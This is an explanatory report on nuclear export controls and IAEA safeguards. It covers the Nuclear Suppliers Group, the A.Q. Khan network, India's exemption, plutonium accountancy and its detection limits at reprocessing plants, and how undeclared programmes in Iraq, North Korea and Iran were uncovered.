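If the company orders a machine tool that can make parts for both centrifuges and aircraft, the trigger list does not cover it, because nobody designed it specially for nuclear use. The dual-use list is for goods like this, which have ordinary industrial uses but could contribute significantly to a weapon or an unsafeguarded nuclear plant. It had 67 categories in 1992, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. Participants keep the entries narrow and technical because many factories need such goods for legitimate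 work. Officials therefore must examine closely who will use the machine and for what.

A buyer might order a slightly less capable machine that falls outside the list. The group adopted a catch-all clause in 2004 to cover such cases. It lets a government control unlisted goods that are or may be intended for a nuclear weapons programme.

If the government refuses to export the machine tool, it notifies the other participants, who should not approve the same sale without first consulting that government. This makes it harder for a buyer to try one country after another, and it protects strict governments from losing business to lenient ones. Refusals can also affect later nuclear orders, because suppliers should be especially cautious about sensitive nuclear exports to a country where more than one participant has refused dual-use goods to local firms or institutions.

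### Consensus without a treaty

Each government in the Nuclear Suppliers Group makes its own licensing decisions, and the group never approves or blocks a sale. Its Guidelines bind a company only where the company's government has written them into national law. *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (2026), delivered on behalf of the group's chair, describes the Guidelines as voluntary. According to its website, the group has "participants" rather than members because no treaty underlies it. It has no formal secretariat or general budget. Japan's mission in Vienna distributes the documents, the United States runs the system for sharing information, and Germany hosts the website.

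As a result, the rules differ between countries. American law also requires a bilateral cooperation agreement before nuclear material can be exported. The law firm Pillsbury considers the American rules on technology broader and less predictable than those elsewhere. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2010), describes its own controls as stringent and dates its nuclear export regulations to the 1990s.

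Changing the Guidelines or admitting a new participant requires unanimous consent. This means that all the main exporters, including Russia and China, have accepted the same rules, but a single objection can block a reform. Even technical updates can be slow. A full review of the lists began in 2010 and took three years to produce 54 amendments. The group now posts agreed changes on its website each year, and the IAEA publishes them together every three years, most recently in April 2026. In slides for the 2026 treaty conference, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) explained that each government chooses which publication to follow. Exporters in two participating countries may therefore use different lists for a while.

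The Nuclear Suppliers Group's current list, *Participants*, has 48 governments. They reaffirmed their commitment to the Guidelines and welcomed the growing number of states that follow them in the public statement from their July 2025 plenary in Cape Town, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. India, Israel and Pakistan are not participants but have declared that they follow the Guidelines. The group does not verify such declarations.

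Some importing states object that supplier states made the rules without them and could use those rules to deny them nuclear technology. In the history the IAEA published, participants reply that they have refused listed items to few NPT parties, and that almost all refusals concerned states with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because participants keep the details of refusals confidential.

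### The Khan network

The most damaging known evasion of these controls was by the network of A.Q. Khan, who took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan in 1975. He first used European suppliers to equip Pakistan's own programme. Many of the parts he wanted were not on any control list, or were listed only in general terms. The Zangger Committee did not add detailed entries for centrifuge equipment until February 1984, when Pakistan was already running centrifuges.

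Khan and his associates began selling to other countries in 1987. Later investigations, mainly by the IAEA, established much of what three customers received.

| Customer | Years | Known supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | 1987 to mid-1990s | Centrifuge drawings and samples, then parts for about 500 machines |
| North Korea | From the 1990s | Nearly two dozen centrifuges, according to Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's president |
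| Libya | 1997 to 2003 | 20 complete centrifuges, parts for about 200 more, and weapon design documents |

Libya also ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a more advanced type but never received a working set. Iraq turned down an offer from the network in 1990 because it suspected a trap.

The network spread its work across many countries, so no single licensing office saw all of it. A factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts, and traders in Dubai handled shipments. Neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates participated in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and the Emirates did not declare that they would follow its Guidelines until 2022. But wider participation would not have been enough, because people in Germany, Switzerland, South Africa and Turkey also worked for the network, and all four countries were participants by 2000.

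Intelligence work exposed the trade. American and British agencies tracked a consignment of centrifuge parts bound for Libya, and in October 2003 German and Italian authorities stopped the ship carrying it, the BBC China. Libya renounced its weapons programme in December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

A week after the confession, President Bush called on the Nuclear Suppliers Group to do more. An American official repeated the appeal at the group's plenary (U.S. State Department, *Statement by Undersecretary of State for Arms Control and International Security Affairs*, 2004). That year the group adopted its catch-all clause, and the Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires all states to control exports that could help spread nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. These reforms came 17 years after the first sale to Iran.

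### The exemption for India and the reactors for Pakistan

The participants in the Nuclear Suppliers Group publicly made an exception to their rules for India, whereas Khan's network had broken the rules in secret. In July 2005 the United States and India announced plans for civil nuclear trade, although India had tested weapons again in 1998 and did not accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities. The group agreed to the exemption in September 2008. Its *India NSG Exemption* (2008) allows suppliers to sell India trigger list and dual-use goods for peaceful use in civil plants under IAEA safeguards.

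In return, India agreed to separate its civil and military plants, adopt an Additional Protocol, strengthen its export controls and continue its moratorium on nuclear testing. Its separation plan put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards.

Supporters of the exemption argued that it would bring more Indian reactors under inspection and commit India to the export rules. Critics replied that it rewarded the country whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation, and that imported fuel would free India's own limited uranium for weapons. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much India has used this opportunity, but the exemption clearly weakened the 1992 rule. That rule required states outside the NPT to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities if they wanted to buy nuclear technology, and the group let India buy it on easier terms.

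Sales to India under the exemption still have to meet the other provisions of the Guidelines, and the 2011 criteria reserve enrichment and reprocessing equipment for parties to the NPT. India has also not been admitted to the NSG. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance* describes the group as divided over India's bid, partly because India is outside the NPT, and a push for its admission in June 2016 failed. India still wants to join, and Slovakia expressed support during a state visit by Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach*.

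China's reactor sales to Pakistan further strained the 1992 rule. The first Chinese power reactor there, a unit of about 300 megawatts at Chashma, started up in 2000. When China joined the group in May 2004, it had already agreed to build a second, which the exception for older contracts allowed. China then went further, adding two more reactors at Chashma, which entered service in 2016 and 2017, and two of about 1,100 megawatts each near Karachi, which followed in 2021 and 2022. Construction of a fifth unit at Chashma began at the end of 2024.

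Pakistan does not accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities, so new contracts would violate the Guidelines. China maintains that its earlier cooperation agreement with Pakistan covers the later reactors. The United States has rejected this reading, but the group has no court to settle the dispute, and China can block any collective decision against itself. India's exemption also made it harder for other participants to object on principle.

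India and Pakistan already had nuclear weapons, so neither case gave a state its first bomb. Pakistan's Chinese-built reactors are under IAEA safeguards, and it makes its weapon plutonium in separate military reactors. But the two cases weakened the incentive to accept full safeguards, because two of the three nuclear-armed states that never joined the NPT can now buy power reactors abroad.

### Whether controls stop programmes or slow them

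Supplier controls imposed after India's 1974 nuclear test did much more harm to its electricity supply than to its weapons programme. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation and other suppliers became much more reluctant, so India had to develop most of its reactors and heavy water production itself. It still tested weapons in 1998, but by the mid-2000s a shortage of uranium kept its nuclear power stations well below capacity.

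In Pakistan, controls delayed the plutonium route but not the bomb. France agreed in 1976 to supply a large reprocessing plant but withdrew in 1978 under American pressure. Pakistan's first reactor for military plutonium did not start up until 1998. By then the country had enriched enough uranium for weapons with Khan's centrifuges. Controlling one route is therefore much less effective if another remains open.

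The US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded in its 1994 report Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy that export controls can rarely stop a determined state on their own. They can, however, make a weapons programme slower and more expensive, and give other policies time to work. In Frustration and Delay (2019), the political scientist Lisa Langdon Koch similarly argues that studies which examine only whether controls prevented a bomb miss the controls' secondary effects on how programmes proceed.

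The length of the delay is difficult to measure because confidential refusals leave little public evidence, and nobody can count the leaders who never started a programme because they expected suppliers to refuse. Slow progress does not prove that controls work, since Libya made little progress even with a willing supplier.

The controls probably work best on reactors and reprocessing plants, which few countries sell and which are hard to deliver unnoticed. They are weaker on centrifuge parts, which Kemp thinks nearly all states could make themselves.

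South Korea is a more encouraging case. It had a secret weapons programme in the 1970s and planned to buy a reprocessing plant from France, but the sale collapsed in 1976 after American pressure, and South Korea then gave up the programme. Losing the plant took away its most direct route to plutonium, but that was only part of the reason, because South Korea also depended on American troops for its defence.

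## How inspectors account for declared material

Suppliers can refuse to sell a state new equipment, but many states already have reactors, and a few non-weapon states have enrichment or reprocessing plants. In those states, the task is to make sure that nuclear material stays in the civil programme. Inspectors use a method much like a financial audit. Plant operators keep records of their material, the state reports the figures to the IAEA, and the agency compares them with what its own inspectors count and measure.

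Non-weapon states in the NPT accept these checks under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, based on the IAEA's model, INFCIRC/153. The agreement also covers material the state has failed to declare. According to the IAEA's Safeguards Glossary, the full procedures begin once uranium is pure enough for enrichment or fuel production, so they do not apply to mines and ore mills. They can end when the state has consumed the material, or when it is too diluted or too scattered in waste to be practically recoverable. A state may also take material out of safeguards for a military use other than weapons, such as submarine propulsion, if it first makes an arrangement with the agency.

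### From the plant's books to the agency's conclusion

A state has to give the IAEA the design of a new plant before any nuclear material arrives. The agency uses the design to divide the plant into material balance areas, where the operator can measure all material that enters or leaves and, when necessary, establish how much is inside. If one step of the process is a commercial secret, the state can ask for a special area around it.

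The operator records each receipt and shipment, along with changes inside the area, such as the plutonium that forms in a reactor. Usually once a year, the operator also takes a physical inventory. At a plant that processes loose material, this means cleaning out the equipment as far as possible and measuring what is there. The national authority then reports the results to the IAEA. (In the European Union, a regional body called Euratom also carries out its own inspections.)

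Inspectors compare the accounts with the plant's operating records and the state's reports, then check the inventory. They group similar containers and test a sample of containers from each group. They can weigh a container and measure the radiation coming through its wall, or take some of the contents for laboratory analysis, which is usually more accurate.

Between visits the agency relies on seals and cameras, which it calls containment and surveillance. A seal shows inspectors whether anyone has opened a container, though it does not keep anyone out. Intact seals and complete footage preserve continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record showing where the material is and that nobody has touched it. Inspectors can then rely on an earlier measurement, but if the record has a gap, they may have to measure again.

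### The accounting equation

At the end of each period the operator closes the books with one equation:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

Material unaccounted for (MUF) equals PB + X − Y − PE, where PB is the opening physical inventory, X is the sum of all increases, Y is the sum of all decreases, and PE is the closing physical inventory. If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 300 and ships 280, it should have 520 kilograms left. If the staff can find only 517, then 3 kilograms are unaccounted for.

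A difference of 3 kilograms can arise even if nobody took any plutonium, because every figure in the equation contains some measurement error. Powder also sticks to equipment, some waste is hard to measure, and people make mistakes in the records. The result can even be negative, in which case the plant appears to have gained plutonium. Inspectors therefore compare the result with its standard deviation, which combines the measurement errors in all four terms. A difference well within the expected error is no cause for alarm, although it does not prove that nothing is missing.

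The expected error depends on the type of plant. The IAEA's standard values, which date from the 1970s, are 0.2 percent for uranium enrichment, 0.5 percent for making plutonium fuel and 1 percent for plutonium reprocessing. The values are 4 percent for stored scrap and 25 percent for stored waste.

### How much material, and how soon

Safeguards under INFCIRC/153 are meant to detect the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material in time. The IAEA has put numbers on both "significant" and "in time". A significant quantity is its planning figure for one weapon, and the deadlines relate to the conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into metal weapon parts. The quantities and conversion times in the table come from the glossary, and the detection goals come from *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman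 2005), a paper by a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or fresh highly enriched uranium | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days for metal, 1 to 3 weeks for compounds | 1 month |
| The same materials in used fuel | The same | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

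The conversion times assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. If it has, the one-month goal is too slow for plutonium metal, because inspectors could meet it and still find the loss weeks after the state had made the weapon parts. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) says that the agency allows a year to detect a gradual diversion, counted from its start. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* points out that the IAEA also accepts longer detection times in states where it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities. In other states the one-month goal still applies, and the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran of it in a July 2025 letter.

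Critics have argued since the 1990s that the significant quantities are too high, because a capable designer could make a weapon with less. The IAEA's figures are higher partly because they allow for material a state would lose in processing. The critics also object that the agency applies the goal to each balance area separately, although a country with several plants could be missing more in total. The practical effect of a lower figure would depend on whether inspectors can count the material or have to measure it.

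### Counting fuel at a power reactor

The IAEA classes most reactors as item facilities, where all the nuclear material stays in units that inspectors can identify and count. Fuel arrives at a power reactor as assemblies, bundles of metal rods with the uranium sealed inside, and nobody needs to open them there. Inspectors count the assemblies, check their identities and test some of them with radiation detectors. Once the operator has loaded the core and closed the reactor, inspectors can seal it and leave the core out of their checks until the reactor next opens, which may be 18 months later. Used assemblies go into a storage pond.

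At such a plant the material unaccounted for should be zero. Inspectors investigate any other result because it points to a problem, such as a bookkeeping mistake. Lyman notes that about two used assemblies from a pressurised-water reactor, a common type of power reactor, contain one significant quantity of plutonium. To divert that much, a state would have to remove two large, intensely radioactive objects without anyone noticing that the count was short.

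When the IPFM reviewed the methods in its *Global Fissile Material Report 2008*, there was no accurate way to measure the plutonium in used fuel. Reactor operators calculate the amount instead, with an uncertainty of 3 to 10 percent and sometimes more. Inspectors do not need an exact figure for each assembly, because if every assembly is present and intact, the plutonium is still inside. Halving the significant quantity would therefore change little at a reactor, since inspectors already notice if a single assembly is missing.

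### Measuring plutonium at a reprocessing plant

Inspectors can count used fuel assemblies until a reprocessing plant cuts them up and dissolves them. After that, the plutonium is in liquids and powders, which inspectors have to measure instead of count. The IAEA calls a plant that handles material in these forms a bulk handling facility. The standard example is the plant at Rokkasho in northern Japan, designed to process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year.

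For accounting, the IAEA divides Rokkasho into five balance areas. In the first, the dissolved fuel passes through a calibrated tank, which gives the first good measurement of the plutonium, with an uncertainty of 0.3 to 1 percent. The other four areas cover separation, waste treatment, conversion to powder and storage. Measurements of the purified plutonium are about as good as the first one, but the waste is much harder to measure, with an uncertainty of 5 to 25 percent. Typically less than 0.5 percent of the plutonium ends up in waste. At Rokkasho that could still be up to 40 kilograms a year, so the uncertainty about the waste alone could exceed a significant quantity.

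The International Panel on Fissile Materials gives a rough calculation for the whole plant. Used fuel is about 1 percent plutonium, so 800 tonnes of fuel contain about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium. With an overall uncertainty of 1 percent, the standard deviation of the yearly balance is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

The loss that inspectors could reliably detect is larger still. The IAEA's outside advisers recommended in the 1970s that safeguards should detect a diversion with a probability of 90 to 95 percent and raise a false alarm no more than 5 percent of the time. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the agency has to set the alarm at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kilograms, to keep false alarms to 5 percent. A loss of exactly 132 kilograms would set off the alarm only half the time, because the measurement error is as likely to hide some of the loss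 as to add to it. For a 95 percent chance, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations larger. This gives the formula that Lyman quotes:

E = 3.29 × δ × A

E is the smallest loss that the accounts should reveal, δ is the relative uncertainty, and A is the amount of plutonium that passes through between inventories. For Rokkasho, E is 3.29 × 0.01 × 8,000, or about 263 kilograms, which is 33 significant quantities. The next table uses the same assumptions to show how likely an alarm would be for smaller losses.

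| Plutonium missing in a year | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 40 kg | 5 | 13% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 160 kg | 20 | 64% |
| 263 kg | 33 | 95% |

If one bomb's worth of plutonium went missing, the yearly balance would look almost the same as if nothing had. To detect a loss of 8 kilograms with the recommended confidence, the plant would need an overall uncertainty of 0.03 percent, about 33 times smaller than the standard value. Even if the IAEA accepted one false alarm every five years, the detectable loss would fall only to about 200 kilograms. If the critics are right that a weapon needs less plutonium than the IAEA assumes, inspectors are even further from being able to detect the loss of one weapon's worth.

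### Miller's critique and the reply

Marvin Miller, a researcher at MIT, made this argument in a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, an advocacy group in Washington. His figure for Rokkasho was 246 kilograms, slightly lower than 263, but it fits the same formula if the plant handles about 7,500 kilograms of plutonium a year instead of 8,000.

The IAEA acknowledged that it could not meet the goal of detecting one significant quantity at such plants, and for a time it used a looser standard based on what its measurements could achieve. Kuperman and colleagues object that the agency had adjusted the standard to fit the safeguards. By 1991 the IAEA's published criteria no longer included the looser standard. Some saw this as a return to stricter accounting, but Lyman suspects that it also hid an embarrassing result.

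Miller suggested closing the books much more often as a partial remedy. In near-real-time accountancy, the operator keeps detailed inventory data up to date and shares them with the IAEA throughout the year. About 154 kilograms of plutonium would pass through Rokkasho in an average week. With a 1 percent error, the formula gives a detectable loss of about 5 kilograms, so a sudden theft of one significant quantity should show up.

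A full physical inventory at a large plant takes about a week, so the operator can't do one every week. The operator instead has to measure or estimate the plutonium while it is moving through the equipment, and the formula leaves out the error in those estimates. One system at Rokkasho that measures plutonium in solution had an uncertainty of 6 percent. A weekly test with a 5 percent false alarm rate would also produce two or three false alarms a year. Slow losses would remain hard to find, since 8 kilograms spread over a year is about 150 grams a week. Adding up the weekly results helps if the errors are random, but not if a badly calibrated instrument is wrong in the same direction every time.

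Inspectors do not depend on the accounts alone. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, the IAEA requires additional measures at large plants because the uncertainty in the accounts amounts to ten significant quantities. Cameras and radiation monitors follow the used fuel until it dissolves, and sensors track the solution from tank to tank. The panel also recommended short-notice inspections to take random samples and check that the plant is running as declared. These measures can reveal someone moving plutonium where it should not go, even if the amount is too small to notice in the yearly balance.

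Kuperman and colleagues consider cameras and seals useful but no substitute for better measurements, because a reprocessing plant has too many pipes, pumps and tanks to watch. They wrote in 2014 that the additional inspection measures recommended for Rokkasho had not yet been put into practice. The IAEA Bulletin (1990) warned that the automation and remote handling that protect workers from radiation in newer plants could also make the material harder for inspectors to reach.

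Both sides accept the arithmetic, and the panel's estimate of the uncertainty is the same as Miller's. They disagree about how far the other measures make up for that uncertainty. The disagreement is hard to settle because the chance that a camera or a surprise visit will catch a diversion depends on what the state tries to do, and no simple formula covers that.

These measures also require cooperation. The team that designed the safeguards at Rokkasho said the most important factor in its success was full cooperation between the IAEA, the state and the operator. Even states with nothing to hide may be reluctant to cooperate. In 2004 inspectors at Brazil's Resende enrichment plant found large parts of it behind walls and coverings, which Brazil said protected commercial secrets. Brazil and the IAEA agreed on access later that year.

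### Discrepancies at working plants

Japan, Britain and France have all had plutonium discrepancies larger than a significant quantity. The best-known case involved a factory at Tokai, Japan, that mixed plutonium with uranium to make reactor fuel. Soon after the factory opened in 1988, staff noticed plutonium powder sticking inside the gloveboxes, the enclosed cabinets where they handled it. The operator and Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, developed a way to measure the powder without taking the equipment apart, but the overall uncertainty was about 15 percent.

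By 1994 the plant had 69 kilograms of plutonium unaccounted for. Fifteen percent of that is about 10 kilograms, so even if all the missing plutonium seemed to be in the gloveboxes, the IAEA could not exclude with 95 percent confidence that somebody had taken a significant quantity. The agency wanted the operator to cut open the gloveboxes and recover the powder. The operator resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute made the discrepancy public, then shut the plant, replaced old gloveboxes and recovered most of the material, at a cost of $100 million. In November 1996 the operator announced that less than 10 kilograms remained unaccounted for, which could still have been more than a significant quantity. The clean-up had taken over two years, while the goal was to detect a loss within one month.

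The reprocessing plant at Tokai had a larger discrepancy. In January 2003 Japan disclosed that since 1977 the plant had measured 206 kilograms less plutonium than the used fuel should have contained, a shortfall of nearly 3 percent. A few months later Japan reduced the figure to 59 kilograms. It explained that 106 kilograms had gone into liquid waste, 29 had decayed into another element and 12 were stuck in the metal casing of the fuel. Lyman questions how Japan could have known these amounts so precisely. But the original 206 kilograms was also imprecise, because it relied on calculations of how much plutonium the reactors had made. Such calculations are often wrong by 3 percent or more, so some of the shortfall may have been calculation error.

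An audit published in February 2005 found 29.6 kilograms of plutonium unaccounted for at Sellafield in England. The operator, British Nuclear Fuels, replied that this did not mean anyone had removed material and called the accounting system at its Thorp reprocessing plant the most advanced in the world. In May the company revealed that a pipe at Thorp had been leaking for months. Liquid containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium, more than 20 significant quantities, had collected inside the plant.

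The leak can be cited as evidence for or against material accountancy. The company's safeguards staff noticed a discrepancy in the accounts in March 2005, before any safety instrument gave a warning, so the accounting did eventually reveal the problem. But the leak had by then gone on for about eight months, and Euratom's inspectors apparently had not noticed it sooner. Four years earlier, the company and Euratom had told an IAEA symposium that near-real-time accountancy was fully operational at Thorp.

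Euratom reported an "unacceptable amount" of plutonium unaccounted for at a fuel plant in Cadarache, France, in 2002, and took about two years to accept the operator's explanation. After the plant closed, the operator expected to find about 8 kilograms of plutonium left in the gloveboxes. By October 2009 the clean-up had recovered 22 kilograms, and the French Atomic Energy Commission thought the total might reach 39 kilograms.

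There is no public evidence that anyone stole or diverted plutonium in any of these cases, and the explanations are all plausible. But inspectors could not have ruled out a diversion in time to respond to one. Kuperman and colleagues conclude that states should not build or expand such plants until safeguards can meet the goals set for them. They counted five commercial reprocessing plants and three commercial plutonium fuel plants in operation at the time, some of them in weapon states. These are a small share of the places the IAEA inspects, and most countries with nuclear power have no such plant.

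### The agency's workload

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the United Nations Security Council in 2026 that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field the year before and worked at over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. The agency's annual safeguards statement for 2025, covered in El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, lists nearly 3,000 field verifications, or about two per location. In 2024 the IAEA carried out slightly more than 3,000 at just over 1,300 locations, so inspectors made about the same number of checks at more places in 2025. Massimo Aparo, who heads the safeguards department, expects its workload to keep growing as more countries turn to nuclear power and has described its resources as limited.

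Large bulk plants take up far more of this effort than reactors do. In 2008 the International Panel on Fissile Materials designed a simplified inspection scheme for reprocessing plants in weapon states, as part of a proposed treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons. It estimated that each plant would need 200 inspector-days a year and about $15 million of equipment, both roughly a fifth of what Rokkasho required. Full safeguards at one such plant would therefore take around 1,000 inspector-days a year, or about 7 percent of the field days Grossi reported worldwide, although the two counts may not use exactly the same definition.

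The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2025 and reached a conclusion for 179 of them. The other 11 have little or no nuclear activity and still use an old form of agreement that limits what the agency can check. The IAEA's board revised that form more than 20 years ago, and the European Union told the board it was concerned about the states that had not updated their agreements.

For 75 states, the agency concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use. For another 95, it drew the weaker conclusion that declared material had remained in peaceful use. It was still assessing whether 63 of these states had undeclared activities, and the other 32 had not brought the Additional Protocol into force.

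## How undeclared production is found, and what Iran shows about losing access

Nuclear material accountancy covers only what a state has declared, so a state could pass every audit of its civil programme while enriching undeclared uranium elsewhere. Iraq was attempting this in the 1980s, and the IAEA found out only after the 1991 Gulf War.

### Iraq in 1991

Iraq belonged to the NPT and had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. Inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad about twice a year, checked the fuel of the declared reactors and found it in order. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on enrichment in other buildings there. The IAEA could request a "special inspection" outside the declared areas, but it had never used this power to look for a hidden plant.

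After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council's ceasefire terms let inspectors go almost anywhere in Iraq. American intelligence helped them with satellite images and a defector's account of the electromagnetic enrichment programme. In June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots while inspectors photographed trucks removing enrichment equipment. Iraq admitted to the programme in July. In September, inspectors found documents on weapon design in Baghdad, and Iraqi guards held them in a car park for four days because the inspectors refused to return the papers.

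These inspections succeeded, but they are a poor model for ordinary safeguards because Iraq had just lost a war and was under sanctions. Other states were unlikely to accept such terms voluntarily.

### North Korea in 1992

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single test in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the Yongbyon reprocessing plant and sampled the waste, which allowed laboratories to date the work. Plutonium-241 decays into americium, which reprocessing removes, so the amount of americium that has built up since then shows roughly when the plutonium was separated. The samples pointed to work in 1989, 1990 and 1991, and the waste did not match the plutonium that North Korea had presented.

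The declaration was therefore false, but the samples could not show how much plutonium North Korea had left out. American intelligence agencies thought it might be enough for one or two weapons. Satellite images showed two undeclared sites at Yongbyon that seemed to hold reprocessing waste, and measurements there might have shown the amount. The IAEA asked for a special inspection in February 1993. North Korea refused, and a month later it announced that it would leave the NPT, though it suspended the decision in June. In 1994 it unloaded the reactor's fuel without letting inspectors set aside the rods that would have revealed the reactor's history.

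North Korea expelled the last inspectors in 2009. In June 2025, Grossi said that the Yongbyon reactor "likely continues" to operate and that reprocessing had probably resumed (UN News, 2025). He also described a new building that resembles the suspected enrichment site at Kangson. The agency has watched Yongbyon from a distance for many years, but it still has to qualify these statements because its inspectors can't go inside.

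### The Additional Protocol

In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to strengthen safeguards. Some changes, such as taking environmental samples at places inspectors already visited, needed no new legal authority. Others required it, and in May 1997 the agency's board approved a model agreement for them, the Additional Protocol. Each state decides whether to sign an agreement based on it.

A state with an Additional Protocol has to tell the IAEA much more about its nuclear industry. It declares its uranium mines, the factories that make centrifuge parts and other sensitive equipment, research that uses no nuclear material, and the purpose of every building on a nuclear site. It also reports its exports of specially designed nuclear equipment and, if asked, confirms its imports. The agency can then look for inconsistencies. If a country makes more centrifuge parts than its declared plants need,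 for example, inspectors will want to know where the rest went.

The protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access" to more places, normally with 24 hours' notice, though this can be as short as two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting. They may request access to a place the state has not declared to take samples. The state may protect commercial secrets, and if it cannot provide access, it must try to answer the agency's questions another way.

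This gives inspectors much less power than they had in Iraq. They need a reason to inspect a particular place, and a government can still refuse them entry. But a refusal is a warning that other governments can respond to.

### What each method can and cannot see

Environmental sampling is the most sensitive method. An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory searches the cloth for tiny particles of uranium or plutonium. The isotopes in a single particle can show whether someone enriched the uranium and how far. In 2003, samples from an Iranian workshop, Kalaye Electric, revealed enriched uranium even though Iran had renovated the building before inspectors took them.

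Inspectors can learn little from a particle about how much material was produced, however, and the particle may have come from somewhere else. They also found highly enriched particles on Iran's centrifuges in 2003, and Iran replied that the parts had arrived contaminated from abroad. After comparing the particles with centrifuge parts from Pakistan, the IAEA concluded in 2005 that most of them had probably come from abroad. Sampling also requires access, which Iran refused for months before letting inspectors take samples at two places of concern in 2020. International Crisis Group, which follows the negotiations, reports that the inspectors used complementary access under the Additional Protocol at one of them.

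Satellites can photograph a site without the host country's permission, and anyone can now buy good images. These can reveal construction, traffic, damage and sometimes heat, but they rarely show what happens indoors or underground. In early 2026 the IAEA saw activity at two bombed Iranian enrichment sites, Natanz and Fordow, but told member states that it could not confirm "the nature and the purpose of the activities", according to Newsday.

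Trade data, such as refused export licences and unusual orders, can reveal a programme before any facility is built. The IAEA has had a team studying such data since the Khan network was exposed. The method works only if companies and governments pass on what they know, and it is less useful against a state that makes its own centrifuges.

The IAEA has no spies of its own and depends on member states for secret intelligence. This can come from intercepted messages or from people inside a programme, so it can reveal a government's plans as well as its buildings. But the governments that supply it have their own interests, and they can be wrong. In March 2003, shortly before the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, the IAEA told the Security Council that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. Its inspectors, who were back in Iraq, had also found no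 sign that the country had revived its nuclear programme. Searches after the invasion showed that the inspectors had been right.

### Who found Natanz and Fordow

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, told reporters in Washington about a secret nuclear site at Natanz. A few months later the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, used commercial satellite images to identify it as a centrifuge plant. Many observers suspect that the exiles got their information from a foreign intelligence service, though nobody has proved it. IAEA inspectors first saw the plant in February 2003.

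Building Natanz in secret was not in itself a violation. The rule that then applied to Iran did not require a state to give the IAEA the design of a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. But Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, for example by testing centrifuges with undeclared uranium. It then accepted a stricter rule, modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to submit design information as soon as it decides to build. In 2007 Iran said it would return to the old rule, although the IAEA maintains that a state cannot do this on its own.

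American, British and French intelligence services found Fordow, a smaller enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. They had been watching it for some years when Iran wrote to the IAEA about it on 21 September 2009. The leaders of the three countries announced the discovery four days later. American officials believed Iran had disclosed the plant because it knew others had found it. They also argued that the plant was too small to make fuel for a power station but large enough to make weapon material. Iran replied that it wanted a protected site in case of an attack, and that it had told the agency in time under the 180-day rule.

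Routine inspections were essential after both discoveries, though they led to neither. Inspectors measured the material, took samples and put both plants under regular checks. In November 2024 Grossi visited both plants and described them as under safeguards and regular inspection (IAEA, 2024).

### The limits and monitoring of the 2015 deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to restrict its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Under the deal, Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it, measured as the gas used in centrifuges. It could run about 5,000 simple centrifuges at Natanz and had to stop enriching at Fordow. American officials estimated that these limits would lengthen the time Iran needed to produce enough material for one weapon from two or three months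 to about a year.

The monitoring went further than the Additional Protocol, which Iran also agreed to apply. Inspectors followed uranium from the mine onwards and watched the workshops that made centrifuge parts. This addressed the problem of hidden plants, because even a small plant that may be hard to see needs centrifuges, and if inspectors know how many a country has made, they can ask where each one is. The IAEA (2025) put the cost of this work, including the Additional Protocol, at 10.4 million euros a year, of which voluntary contributions covered 4.6 million.

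The deal had end dates, which critics considered its main weakness. The Security Council resolution that endorsed it, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, was to expire in October 2025, ten years after the deal took formal effect. Some limits would have lasted longer, including the 15-year cap on enrichment.

In practice the deal broke down much earlier. The United States withdrew in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended the agency's access to its centrifuge workshops, and in April it began enriching to 60 percent.

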